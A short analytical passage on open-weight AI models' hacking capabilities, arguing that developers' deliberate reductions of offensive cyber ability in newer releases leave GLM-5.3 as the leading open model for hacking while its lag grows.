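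Hacking may be the first field where the lag grows before any general stop. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. In October the best open model on Epoch's cyber index was still GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. If later open models are deliberately made weaker at hacking, GLM-5.3 remains the best open model for it, and its lag grows by a month every month while the general index shows no change. Users may be able to train some of the ability back into the newer models, since they have the weights. Ergo and its successors could also overtake GLM-5.3 at hacking, unless American developers hold back the same skills.
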